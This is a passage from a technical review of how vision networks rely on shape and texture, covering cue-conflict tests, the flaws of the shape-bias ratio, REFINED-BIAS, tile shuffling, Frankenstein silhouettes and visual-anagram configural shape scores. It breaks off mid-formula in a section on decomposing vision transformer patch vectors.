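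To put elephant skin on a cat, they used style transfer, a technique that runs both photographs through a CNN. For the cat, it records how strongly the network's filters respond at each position, which captures roughly what is where. For the skin, it records how strongly each pair of filters $k$ and $l$ responds at the same positions, added up over the whole picture:

$$G_{kl} = \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\, A^l_{ij}$$

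The sums record which patterns occur together in the skin, but not where they occur. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the network's responses to it resemble those to the cat, and the sums of those responses resemble the skin's. The method was used because the result still looks something like a photograph, whereas silhouettes and edge drawings are unlike the images the models were trained on.

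Ten people and four networks classified 1,280 of these images. The instructions for people mentioned neither shape nor texture, and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks therefore chose the texture more often than the shape.

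### What the ratio leaves out

The formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose three models classify 1,200 cue-conflict images with these invented results.

| Model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 100 | 800 | 75% |
| B | 90 | 30 | 1,080 | 75% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 600 | 50% |

Models A and B have the same shape bias, but A named one of the two objects in a third of the images and B did so in only a tenth. If further training turned C into A, the model would become worse at recognising textures and no better at recognising shapes, yet its shape bias would rise by 25 points.

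In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored in several ResNets from 32 bits to 2. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, as expected, but the shape bias measured by the cue-conflict test rose. Lowering the networks' precision is unlikely to have improved their recognition of shapes. In Kim and colleagues' own test, described below, the networks became worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

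The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are allowed. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, a list without "rabbit" changes its answer to "cat". Kim and colleagues averaged the results of many CNNs on the cue-conflict images. When the networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, their answers matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%, a shape bias of 16%. When they were limited to 16 categories, the figures were 20% and 30%, a shape bias of 40%. However, people in the original experiment also chose from 16 categories, so giving the networks the full list makes their task harder than the human one.

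### Texture inside the outline only

Baker and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test at about the same time. They filled 40 silhouettes with textures from other objects, for example a camel with a zebra's stripes or a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and gave them to VGG-19. The network's top label matched the shape for 5 images, the texture for 4 and neither for the other 31. On average, the correct shape label ranked 209th out of 1,000. In pilot studies, people readily named all the shapes.

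The formula above gives VGG-19 a shape bias of 56% on these images, but this figure is not very informative because the network failed on most of them. Baker and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the two labels directly, regardless of their rank. The texture label had the higher probability 23 times and the shape label 17 times, so this scoring reverses the preference.

The results differed greatly between manufactured objects and animals. For manufactured objects, the shape label ranked above the texture label in 14 of 20 images, and its average probability was 17.9%. For animals, it ranked higher in only 3 of 20 images and averaged 1.75%. The texture label's average probability was similar in both groups, at 3.2% and 3.7%. The difference may arise because even small stretches of a trombone's or an abacus's contour are distinctive, while an animal's outline varies with its posture.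 A test with more animals would have made the same network look more dependent on texture. VGG-19 is long out of use, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the choice of objects could affect tests of any model in the same way.

### Are shape and texture really separate in these images?

A network that answers "bottle" to a cat made of small bottles may have recognised the bottles by their shape. Burgert and colleagues object that the textures in the cue-conflict images contain parts of outlines as well as colour. They also point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background, so it covers a larger area than the shape. Because a CNN adds up evidence from all positions, the extra area alone could favour the texture label. Finally, they object that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category as a silhouette, which may have encouraged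 them to match outlines.

Kim and colleagues tested how recognisable the cues are. They had 88 people each classify 100 images from the cue-conflict set and a new set, half by shape and half by texture. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. For the cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People are unlikely to choose a texture they can't recognise, so part of their 95.9% shape bias may come from illegible textures rather than a preference for shape.

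To check what style transfer preserves, they also compared how well networks recognised each category from its stylised shape, its silhouette and its edges. The ranking of categories by stylised shape resembled the ranking by edges but not by silhouettes, which suggests that the "shape" in the test consists mostly of local contours. The ranking by stylised texture was also related to the rankings by pure shape, so the textures probably retained some shape.

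Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, doesn't mix the cues. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten of these are easy to recognise by shape, such as a clock or an hourglass, and ten by texture, such as a strawberry or brain coral. Each image presents one cue in a form as free of the other as possible, and the network ranks all its categories. If the correct shape label has rank $r_i$ for image $i$, then over $N$ images

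$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 100 give a mean of $(1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 \approx 0.50$, so a near miss scores much higher than a complete failure. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way, and shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. Human agreement on the new images was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. CNNs classified shape correctly 46% of the time and texture 63% of the time.

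Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. An ordinary ImageNet version had a texture preference of 0.49 on the REFINED-BIAS images, which is almost no preference, and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Four families of training expected to promote shape all significantly raised the shape preference on the REFINED-BIAS images. Two of these families, including the one that trains networks on conflicting cues, made no significant difference on the cue-conflict images. Adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny changes to the pixels, greatly increased shape bias on the cue-conflict images but did not significantly change it on the REFINED-BIAS images.

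The new test is better in most respects, but the evidence for it is partly circular. Kim and colleagues judged the two tests by whether the results matched what they expected of each kind of training, so those expected results can't also count as findings. Some families contained only three networks. The new test also leaves open what a network would do with a clock that has the surface of a strawberry, even if it recognises clocks by shape and strawberries by texture.

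### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one kind of cue in an ordinary photograph, rather than setting cues against each other, and measure how much of its original accuracy a model keeps. To weaken shape, they divide the photograph into a grid and shuffle the tiles or rotate each one in place. To weaken texture, they use the edge-preserving smoothing mentioned earlier (a bilateral filter) or a Gaussian blur, which also softens the edges. To weaken colour, they convert the photograph to greyscale or shuffle its colour channels.

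Twenty people took part in the comparison with models. There were 50 photographs in each of 16 categories, and no participant saw more than one version of a photograph. Participants chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of silhouette icons, and could also click "not clear". The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| | Tiles shuffled, 3 by 3 | Tiles shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
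|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when the tiles were too small to hold much of a contour than when the fine texture was missing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. They add that this reliance on local shape may explain the texture answers in the cue-conflict test.

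The conclusion about local shape is plausible, but the two treatments aren't equally strong. The 6-by-6 shuffle removes about four-fifths of the shape by Burgert and colleagues' measure, but the bilateral filter removes only about half of the texture. The basic ResNet-50 might lose far more than a fifth of its accuracy if a filter could remove four-fifths of the texture without touching the contours. Nobody has such a filter, and it isn't clear how to equate an amount of shape with an amount of texture. The researchers also acknowledge that some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble these treatments, which could give networks trained with them an advantage.

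Colour made little difference in the table, though the basic ResNet-50 lost 8% of its accuracy in greyscale. Burgert and colleagues repeated the tests after training ResNet-50 from scratch on medical and satellite images, and found that it relied on different cues depending on the images it learned from. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections, such as skin and tissue images. On satellite and aerial images, removing texture reduced accuracy most, probably because fields and residential areas look like patterns from above.

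### Winning a conflict and being necessary

A network can classify an image by texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still recognise photographs whose texture has been removed. Suppose that evidence adds up, and that a cat's contours give "cat" 3 points and its fur another 2. If smoothing removes the fur texture, "cat" still wins with 3 points as long as no other category has more than 2, so a suppression test would find little reliance on texture. If elephant skin worth 4 points instead covers the cat and the background, "elephant" beats "cat" by 4 to 3, and a cue-conflict test would record a texture answer from the same network.

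This distinction is central to *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper arguing that CNNs are texture-biased by design. Kayyam agrees with the objection to textured backgrounds, but also objects that suppressing a cue never removes it completely. He attributes the bias to the architecture of CNNs. Their filters cover small areas, which favours local patterns, and pooling responses from neighbouring positions discards the exact spatial relations that make up a global shape. He thinks more data would hide the bias without removing it, and that it would return when the images changed.

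The experiment used images of 28 by 28 pixels. In training, every square contained a grating and every circle contained dots, so either shape or texture was enough to solve the task. In the test images, the textures were swapped, and a CNN classified these images by texture. It also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so both tests showed that it relied more on texture. A version with sparser internal activity relied more on shape, but this didn't carry over to textured versions of two standard sets of small images.

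The experiment shows that networks can ignore a perfectly reliable shape cue, but it is weak evidence that convolution is the cause. Kayyam tested a vision transformer and a plain network with no built-in spatial structure, and both did better with texture alone too, so convolution can't be the only cause. The task may make texture the easier cue, since a small circle and a small square differ mainly at the corners, while dots and gratings differ all over the object. The table from Burgert and colleagues is also evidence against a purely architectural explanation. Under fine shuffling, ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much of its accuracy with modern training as with basic training, even though the architecture was the same.

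Some researchers doubt that it is worth forcing models to choose between cues. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) proposes that robust vision may depend on integrating local texture with the overall arrangement of an object's parts.

### Adding shading to the shape

Most of these tests reduce shape to contours, and a silhouette filled with texture loses a real object's shading and the shadows it casts on itself. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, kept both by starting from computer models instead of photographs. They rendered 100 three-dimensional models from ten categories in white, each from 12 directions, and combined every view with 100 textures taken from objects in the same categories. They multiplied each texture by the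 grey values of the rendering to preserve the shading, and by a plain silhouette to make a flat version of the same picture. This gave 120,000 shaded images and 120,000 flat ones.

| | Flat | Shaded |
|---|---|---|
| People asked for the shape | 87% | 92% |
| Networks, answers that match the shape | 35% | 46% |
| Networks, answers that match the texture | 27% | 19% |

The network figures are averages over three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and Swin. Their average shape bias rose from 56% on flat images to 70% on shaded ones. Only Swin relied more on texture than on shape for flat images, and none of the networks did for shaded ones.

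Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that people and networks had different tasks. They told people which cue to name, in separate blocks of trials, but gave the networks no instructions. People asked for the texture of a flat image were right 56% of the time. Cutler and colleagues argue that the difference in tasks can't explain the human advantage for shape, because even if every texture answer counted as a correct shape answer, the networks would average only about 62%, and none would match people's 87%. This is a good argument, although their scoring may have lowered the networks' figures somewhat. They added up the probabilities of selected ImageNet categories. For birds they selected nine kinds, such as robins and magpies, so a network that recognised the shape as a hen would have got no credit.

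Shading also seems to help people and networks in different ways. From a typical viewpoint, such as the side view of an elephant, people named 95% of the shapes with or without shading. From an unusual one, such as the back, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. Shading raised the networks' accuracy by 12 points from typical viewpoints but only 8 from unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, whereas networks treat it as one more surface pattern that resembles their training photographs. That may be right, but people already scored 95% from typical viewpoints without shading and had almost no room to improve, so a ceiling effect partly explains why shading helped them only from unusual ones.

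The tests lead to very different conclusions about one standard network, the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The values in the table come from the published shape or texture scores.

| Images | Shape bias or preference |
|---|---|
| Style transfer (Geirhos and colleagues) | 22% |
| Cues shown separately (Kim and colleagues) | 51% |
| Flat renderings (Cutler and colleagues) | 56% |
| Shaded renderings (Cutler and colleagues) | 69% |

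The images in the third row have nothing inside the outline except the false texture, yet the network chose shape more often than it did with style transfer. Scoring and categories also differ between studies. A figure such as "22% shape bias" therefore depends on both the network and the set of images, and it can't be compared with a figure from another set.

### Outlines filled with crosses

This does not mean that networks have caught up with people on overall shape. In a study for the journal *iScience*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories, according to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. Some became black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture, such as fur without an outline. A third group showed many small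 copies of an object filling the picture, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. The German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk (2026) reports that all the networks did worse than people when only the overall silhouette could identify the object. Neither report gives accuracies, so it is unclear how far behind the best networks were.

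In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled outlines with many small crosses. People still named the objects easily. Most of the networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" or "nematode". These are all ImageNet categories, and most are reasonable descriptions of a field of crosses. "Crossword puzzle" was also a common wrong answer in Jain and colleagues' masking experiments.

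The crosses make a stricter test than a plain silhouette because they add a strong local pattern that belongs to none of the animals. They also break up the figure's edge at close range, so a network can't rely on short stretches of smooth contour. The result therefore fits both the view that CNNs rely on texture and the view that they rely on local shape. It is evidence against the view that most current networks recognise the whole outline regardless of what fills it.

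### Training that shifts the balance

If a network relies on texture because texture is enough to classify its training photographs, it should rely on texture less when texture stops being informative. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. The style is unrelated to the category, so the network has to use something else. They confirmed that local texture was no longer enough by testing networks that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Such a network had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the stylised ones, even when trained on stylised images.

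A full ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2% instead of 76.1%. Training on both sets and then again on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%. Geirhos and colleagues used one stylisation method for training and another for the test, so the network could not just have learned to ignore one method's artefacts, though it may still have learned something general about pictures with painted surfaces.

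The gain looks much smaller on other images. On Cutler and colleagues' flat renderings, a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised photographs had a shape bias of 58%, only two points higher than the ordinary version. The results don't directly conflict, because the network with 81% was trained on stylised images alone. But the stylised training that preserves accuracy on photographs may raise shape bias less than readers would expect from the well-known 81% result.

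Developmental training is based on the idea that babies prefer shape because their early vision is blurred. Cutler and colleagues tested a version in which the network trained on photographs ranging from unblurred to heavily blurred. The network reached 59% on the flat images and 70% on the shaded ones, again only slightly more than the ordinary network.

Training a network directly on the task has a much larger effect. Cutler and colleagues took ViT, which had named 62% of the shaded shapes, and trained it further to name shapes and disregard texture. In one version they trained only the last layer, which can only reweight information that the earlier layers already extract. Accuracy still rose to 97.7% on shaded images and was 83.4% on flat ones, which were not part of the training. The network had evidently been extracting much of the necessary information already but giving it too little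 weight. This bears on the latency problem described by Baker and colleagues, in which a network encodes shape but doesn't use it.

The figures probably overstate how well the networks recognize shape in general. All the images showed the same 100 objects, and Cutler and colleagues set aside a fifth of the images for validation, apparently splitting them by image rather than by object. The network may therefore have learned these particular objects. When all its layers were trained, using only typical views, ViT also named 97.2% of the flat shapes seen from unusual viewpoints, more than people did. It had either learned something very general about outlines or become familiar with these objects.

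ImageNet's ordinary labels may also encourage networks to use texture. People in these experiments tell a dog from a bird, but a network trained on ImageNet must tell one breed of terrier from another. Cutler and colleagues point out that people also pay more attention to texture when making such fine distinctions.

The amount of training data may also affect how much a model relies on shape or texture. Cutler and colleagues found that ViT relied on texture least and Swin most, whereas Kim and colleagues found that Swin was more sensitive to shape than ViT. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Cutler and colleagues' ViT was trained on around 300 times as many images as their Swin, while Kim and colleagues compared architectures with the same training.

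### Learning from language

Of the twelve models that Burgert and colleagues tested, CLIP came closest to people. The researchers suggest that learning to match images with captions makes a model rely more on a picture's meaning than on its surface. Their table leaves this uncertain, because DeiT, which learns from category labels without captions, kept 73% of its accuracy under fine shuffling, compared with 76% for CLIP. In REFINED-BIAS, all the tested versions of OpenCLIP, an open model of the same type as CLIP, relied more on shape, but so did all the versions of DINOv2, which learns without text. Both kinds of model were trained on very large collections, so scale may explain some of the apparent effect of language. In Kato, He and colleagues' comparison, networks trained on images with text also behaved more like people overall, but according to dpa-AFX they lost that advantage when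 the test disrupted or isolated the overall shape.

Language can also enter training without any captions for individual images. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, give a language model a description of each category and compute how similar the descriptions are to one another. In their explicit method, training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l \rVert^2$$

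where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, $S_v$ holds the similarities between the network's vectors for $N$ images, $S_l$ holds the similarities between the descriptions of their categories, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. If the descriptions of a cat and a lynx are similar, the term pushes the network to give their pictures similar vectors. An implicit method instead passes the image features through a frozen piece of a language model.

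In one of their experiments, they trained networks to classify portraits as women or men on a set in which nearly all the women were blonde and the men were not, then tested them on non-blonde women and blonde men. Without language guidance, the network classified only 28% of the non-blonde women correctly, because hair colour had been such a reliable cue in training. Explicit guidance raised this to 48% and implicit guidance to 54%. On small photographs with a different colour tint for each category, accuracy rose only from 16.5% to about 18%. Language guidance can weaken a misleading colour cue, but the networks in these tests still depended on it heavily.

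Evidence of this kind is thin for the assistants people use. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes clinical vision tests that Katherine Storrs and Gene Tangtartharakul gave to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The assistants were excellent at recognising objects, including a banana in outline and a bear in silhouette, but did badly at apparently simpler tasks, such as comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes. An assistant may therefore be able to name a silhouette without having a general ability to perceive shape. Unlike an unfamiliar shape, a bear has a name and many similar pictures in the training data.

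Vision-language assistants also accept instructions, which plain classifiers don't. When Geirhos and colleagues told one group of people to go by texture, the median response took 942 milliseconds, compared with 827 for a group told to go by shape and 828 for a group given neutral instructions. People seem to go by shape even without being told to. Researchers can try the same with a vision-language model by showing it one cue-conflict image with a neutral question, a question about the shape and a question about the surface. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), by Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, covers this subject, and Burgert and colleagues cite it for the finding that vision-language models use shape in a more human-like way.

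A higher shape bias does not by itself show that a prompt has made a model better at using shape. Suppose a model gives 300 shape answers and 300 texture answers, and a question about the shape changes the counts to 300 and 100. The shape bias rises from 50% to 75%, but only because the model gives fewer texture answers. If the counts change to 450 and 150 instead, the shape bias is also 75%, but the model has named the correct shape in 150 more images. The tester also needs a control prompt that changes the wording but asks for the same cue, since a longer or stranger question can alter the answers by itself.

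## Rearranging an object's parts

A model that answers by shape in a cue-conflict test may have recognised the tip of an ear, or it may have used the position of the ears relative to the back, legs and tail, and the test can't distinguish the two. To isolate this configural information, testers keep an object's pieces but rearrange them. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the original arrangement. A different answer means that either the arrangement mattered or the cutting damaged the pieces.

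### Adding up small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network, BagNet, that cannot use arrangement at all. It resembles a ResNet, but each of its units responds to a small square of the image, at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The network computes how strongly each square $x_p$ supports category $c$ and averages this evidence over all $P$ positions:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} s_c(x_p)$$

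The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so moving the squares around leaves $z_c$ unchanged, apart from squares that straddle a cut. Even so, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues report in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that BagNet's accuracy on ImageNet is 41%, 55% and 61% for the three sizes of square. An ordinary ResNet-50, which takes in the whole picture, reaches about 76%. Most of what a network needs for ImageNet therefore fits into squares of 33 pixels, and training on ImageNet does little to force it to learn arrangements.

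Tile shuffling is the equivalent test for networks that could use arrangement. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* describes an experiment in which Keshvari and colleagues cut 640 photographs from eight ImageNet categories into grids of between 4 by 4 and 32 by 32 tiles. They jumbled the tiles in one version, greyed out alternate tiles in another and did both in a third. Jumbling reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 and of people by similar amounts. Greying out tiles reduced the network's accuracy more than jumbling did, even though the remaining tiles were in place. Perhaps too much of the object was missing, or grey squares look too unlike anything in a photograph. Either way, the drop in accuracy after shuffling doesn't directly measure how much a network relies on arrangement.

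### Frankenstein silhouettes

Each tile of a photograph contains colour and fur as well as contours, so a model may be able to name the animal without using the tiles' arrangement. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) used animal silhouettes, which have no colour or fur. They cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half from left to right and rejoined the halves. They call the result a Frankenstein. It keeps nearly all the local contours but changes their arrangement, so that a bear's hind legs, for example, are under its head.

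People's accuracy fell on the Frankensteins, but the CNNs' accuracy did not. This agrees with the earlier test of VGG-19 on six scrambled silhouettes. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), changes to training and architecture meant to make networks more brain-like did not produce configural processing, and no network accurately predicted people's answers trial by trial. Elder speculates that networks would have to learn a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

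Recordings of brain activity also suggest that people respond to more than local contour. *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady-State Visual Evoked Potentials* compared 32 people's responses to natural animal shapes with their responses to artificial shapes of matched curvature. Differences emerged 170 to 280 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and the natural shapes still produced distinct responses when all the local statistics matched.

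Doshi and colleagues point out two weaknesses of Frankensteins. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape, such as a cat seen from the front, barely changes it, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Another problem is that if the halves don't line up, the outline has a step that no animal has, which may confuse people more than it confuses a network.

### Tolerance and blindness

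*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* concludes from the earlier silhouette tests that networks use local contour features but seem to have no access to global shape. That is a strong conclusion, and it isn't justified just because a network gives the same answer after an object's parts are rearranged. People kept nearly all their accuracy on the photographs that Burgert and colleagues shuffled in 3-by-3 tiles. They could obviously see that the dog's head was below its tail, but "dog" was still the best name for the picture.

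A network that answers "bear" to a Frankenstein bear may be doing the same. It has no category for bears with reversed legs, so "bear" may be the best label it can give even if its internal representation reflects the change. The arrangement can also lower the network's confidence without changing its answer, as when the probability of "bear" falls from 0.90 to 0.55. Testers should therefore record probabilities as well as labels and, where they can, give the network a task that depends on arrangement.

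The position of the eyes and mouth helps to distinguish one person from another, whereas the position of the windows on a house doesn't help much in recognising it as a house. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* altered either the features of a face, for example by exchanging the eyes or mouth, or their placement, and measured how much the representation in a face-recognition network changed. The networks responded to placement as well as features, so CNNs can evidently learn configural information in at least one domain.

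The false lines at tile borders can cause the opposite error, in which a model appears to depend on arrangement only because the cuts interfered with recognition. Smaller tiles make this worse because they add more borders while also removing more of the arrangement.

### Scrambling features inside a network

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided false contours by leaving the image intact and scrambling the network's internal features. They used a base CNN whose final units could each respond only to a square patch of the image, with a fixed width between 11 and 227 pixels. After training it to name objects, they froze it and removed its classification layer, which left a grid of vectors, each describing one patch.

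Farahat and colleagues then trained a follow-up CNN to name the object from this grid. One version received the vectors in their proper places, and another received them in a random order that was the same for every image. If the arrangement contained no useful information, the two versions should do equally well. A control version had the same number of extra layers but could not combine neighbouring vectors, so it showed how much of any improvement came from depth alone.

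For sketches (75,471 drawings in 125 categories), the follow-up network greatly improved accuracy when the base network had small squares, but scrambling reduced that improvement. For colour photographs of animals and for ImageNet, the improvement was small and disappeared with scrambling. The control version brought only slight gains on all three collections. When Farahat and colleagues trained the follow-up network on properly placed vectors and scrambled them only during testing, accuracy fell slightly for the animal photographs and drastically for the sketches.

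CNNs can therefore learn spatial relations if the training images make them useful. A fixed scramble may understate how much they learn, because it puts the same distant features next to each other in every image, and the follow-up network could learn some relations between them. Scrambling also affected some ImageNet categories much more than others. Farahat and colleagues conclude that CNNs learn arrangement up to an intermediate scale, rather than an object's global shape. This is compatible with Baker and Elder's result, because a network trained on photographs may not use an animal's overall arrangement even though a similar network trained on sketches would learn to use some of it.

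### Two animals from the same pieces

Visual anagrams make arrangement necessary for the correct answer without breaking the picture into obvious fragments. An anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that form a wolf, for example, in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Doshi and colleagues adapted an existing method that uses a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each step. Here, the program works on both pictures at once. Let $z$ be the unfinished picture and $\Pi$ the rearrangement of its pieces. The program estimates the noise to remove from $z$ to make a wolf, $\epsilon_{\text{wolf}}$, and from $\Pi(z)$ to make an elephant, $\epsilon_{\text{elephant}}$. It then undoes the rearrangement in the elephant estimate and adds the two:

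$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{wolf}}(z) + \Pi^{-1}\big(\epsilon_{\text{elephant}}(\Pi(z))\big)$$

Each step therefore improves both animals, and the pieces fit together in either arrangement. The program's prompts specify paintings in simple black paint on a grey background, which keeps the style the same. The collection has 72 pairs from nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf.

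A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With $N$ pairs, images $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$, and correct labels $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$, the configural shape score of a model $f$ is

$$\text{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would score $1/81$, or about 1.2%. A model that ignored arrangement completely would do even worse, because it would give both pictures the same label and never get a pair right. It could still name half of the individual pictures correctly, which is why the score requires both.

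People saw the 144 pictures in random order. Each picture appeared for 750 milliseconds, followed by a mask of grey noise for 500 milliseconds, and then people chose one of nine icons. For the models, Doshi and colleagues took the highest score among each animal's ImageNet categories. Lizards have 11 categories and elephants only three, which may have favoured lizards slightly.

The best of the 86 trained models came close to people, and the worst were near chance. The table shows some of them.

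| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs correct, out of 72 | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images and text | | 56 | 78% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images and text | 75% | 56 | 78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84% | 44 | 61% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 76% | 17 | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | | 12 | 17% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Labelled images | 61% | 4 | 6% |
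| BagNet, 17 pixels | Labelled images | 55% | 1 | 1% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Labelled images | 41% | 2 | 3% |

BagNet controls for the seams. When the pieces move, new patterns form where they meet, and a model might recognise the animal from these patterns alone. The pieces are 64 pixels wide, so a BagNet that uses 33-pixel squares can detect the patterns at the seams but not the overall arrangement. It named both animals in only four pairs. The seams may still help a model that can combine evidence from several of them, but such a model would already be using arrangement.

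### Shape without a forced choice

The configural shape score avoids the main ambiguity of shape bias, which can rise just because a model gets worse at recognising textures. In an anagram pair, both pictures have the same texture and it doesn't compete with the shape, so suppressing texture can't by itself produce two correct answers. A model can also use texture without lowering its score, as long as it uses the arrangement of the parts too.

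Training on stylised images, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer all raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the configural shape score. Across all 86 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

Doshi and colleagues also found that the configural shape score correlated more strongly than shape bias did with resistance to noise (0.81 against 0.62) and with reliance on the object rather than its background (0.76 against 0.32). These correlations are hard to interpret causally because many of the 86 models are variants of one another, and larger models trained on more images probably do better at all of these tasks.

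The comparison of SigLIP with the supervised ViT has a similar problem. Their ImageNet accuracies are almost equal, but the ViT was trained on ImageNet labels, while SigLIP matched images to category names without such training, so SigLIP may be a much stronger vision model. It also learned from images and text on the web, where paintings are common, whereas ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. Some of the supervised models may have failed because they don't recognise black paintings of animals, however the pieces are arranged.

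Doshi and colleagues partly answered this objection by comparing the networks' internal representations. They selected 60 pairs of pictures of each of three kinds: the same pieces forming different animals, different pieces forming different animals, and different pieces forming the same animal. They then measured how similar the representations of the two pictures in each pair were at each layer. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same pieces were the most similar. Pictures of the same animal began to grow more similar just past the middle layers, and by the final layers it made no difference whether two pictures shared their pieces. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces remained the most similar throughout. This shows that the pieces dominated ResNet-50's representation, not just that the unfamiliar style lowered its accuracy.

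### Limiting attention by distance

A transformer can only combine information from different patches through attention, so Doshi and colleagues restricted attention to find out where in the network the model encodes the arrangement of an object's parts. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within a radius of one or two steps, counted horizontally and vertically. In the other, it could attend only to patches outside that radius. They restricted one stage of the network at a time and let the classification token attend to every patch.

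In DINOv2-B/14, limiting attention to nearby patches changed the classification token and sharply reduced the configural shape score, especially in the middle layers. Limiting attention to distant patches had little or no effect. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues conclude that interactions over more than two patches are necessary and sufficient for DINOv2's score.

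However, the two conditions remove very different numbers of patches from each patch's attention. A radius of two steps contains 13 of the 256 patches in DINOv2's grid, including the centre, so the "nearby only" condition removes about 95% of patches and the "distant only" condition about 5%. Some of the damage may come from the number of patches removed rather than their distance. The supervised ViT is a useful check because it lost a similar share of patches and was less affected, but its score was already so low that it could not fall much. A better control would remove the same number of patches at random distances.

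Two steps is also a short distance. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, so a 64-pixel anagram piece spans more than four of them. An interaction over three patches can therefore lie within a single piece and contain no information about how the pieces are arranged. Masks with radii of five or more patches would test this more directly.

### Separating position from content

A follow-up paper, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), reports that models with high configural shape scores keep the layout of the patches intact into deeper layers while adding context from other patches to what each patch represents. Removing the influence of context in the middle layers made the score collapse.

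*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the method in detail. It splits the vector of patch $p$ for image $x$ into three parts:

$$f^{(p)}(x) = \mu + \mu_{\text{pos}}^{(p)} + \mu_{\text{con}}^{(p)}(x)$$

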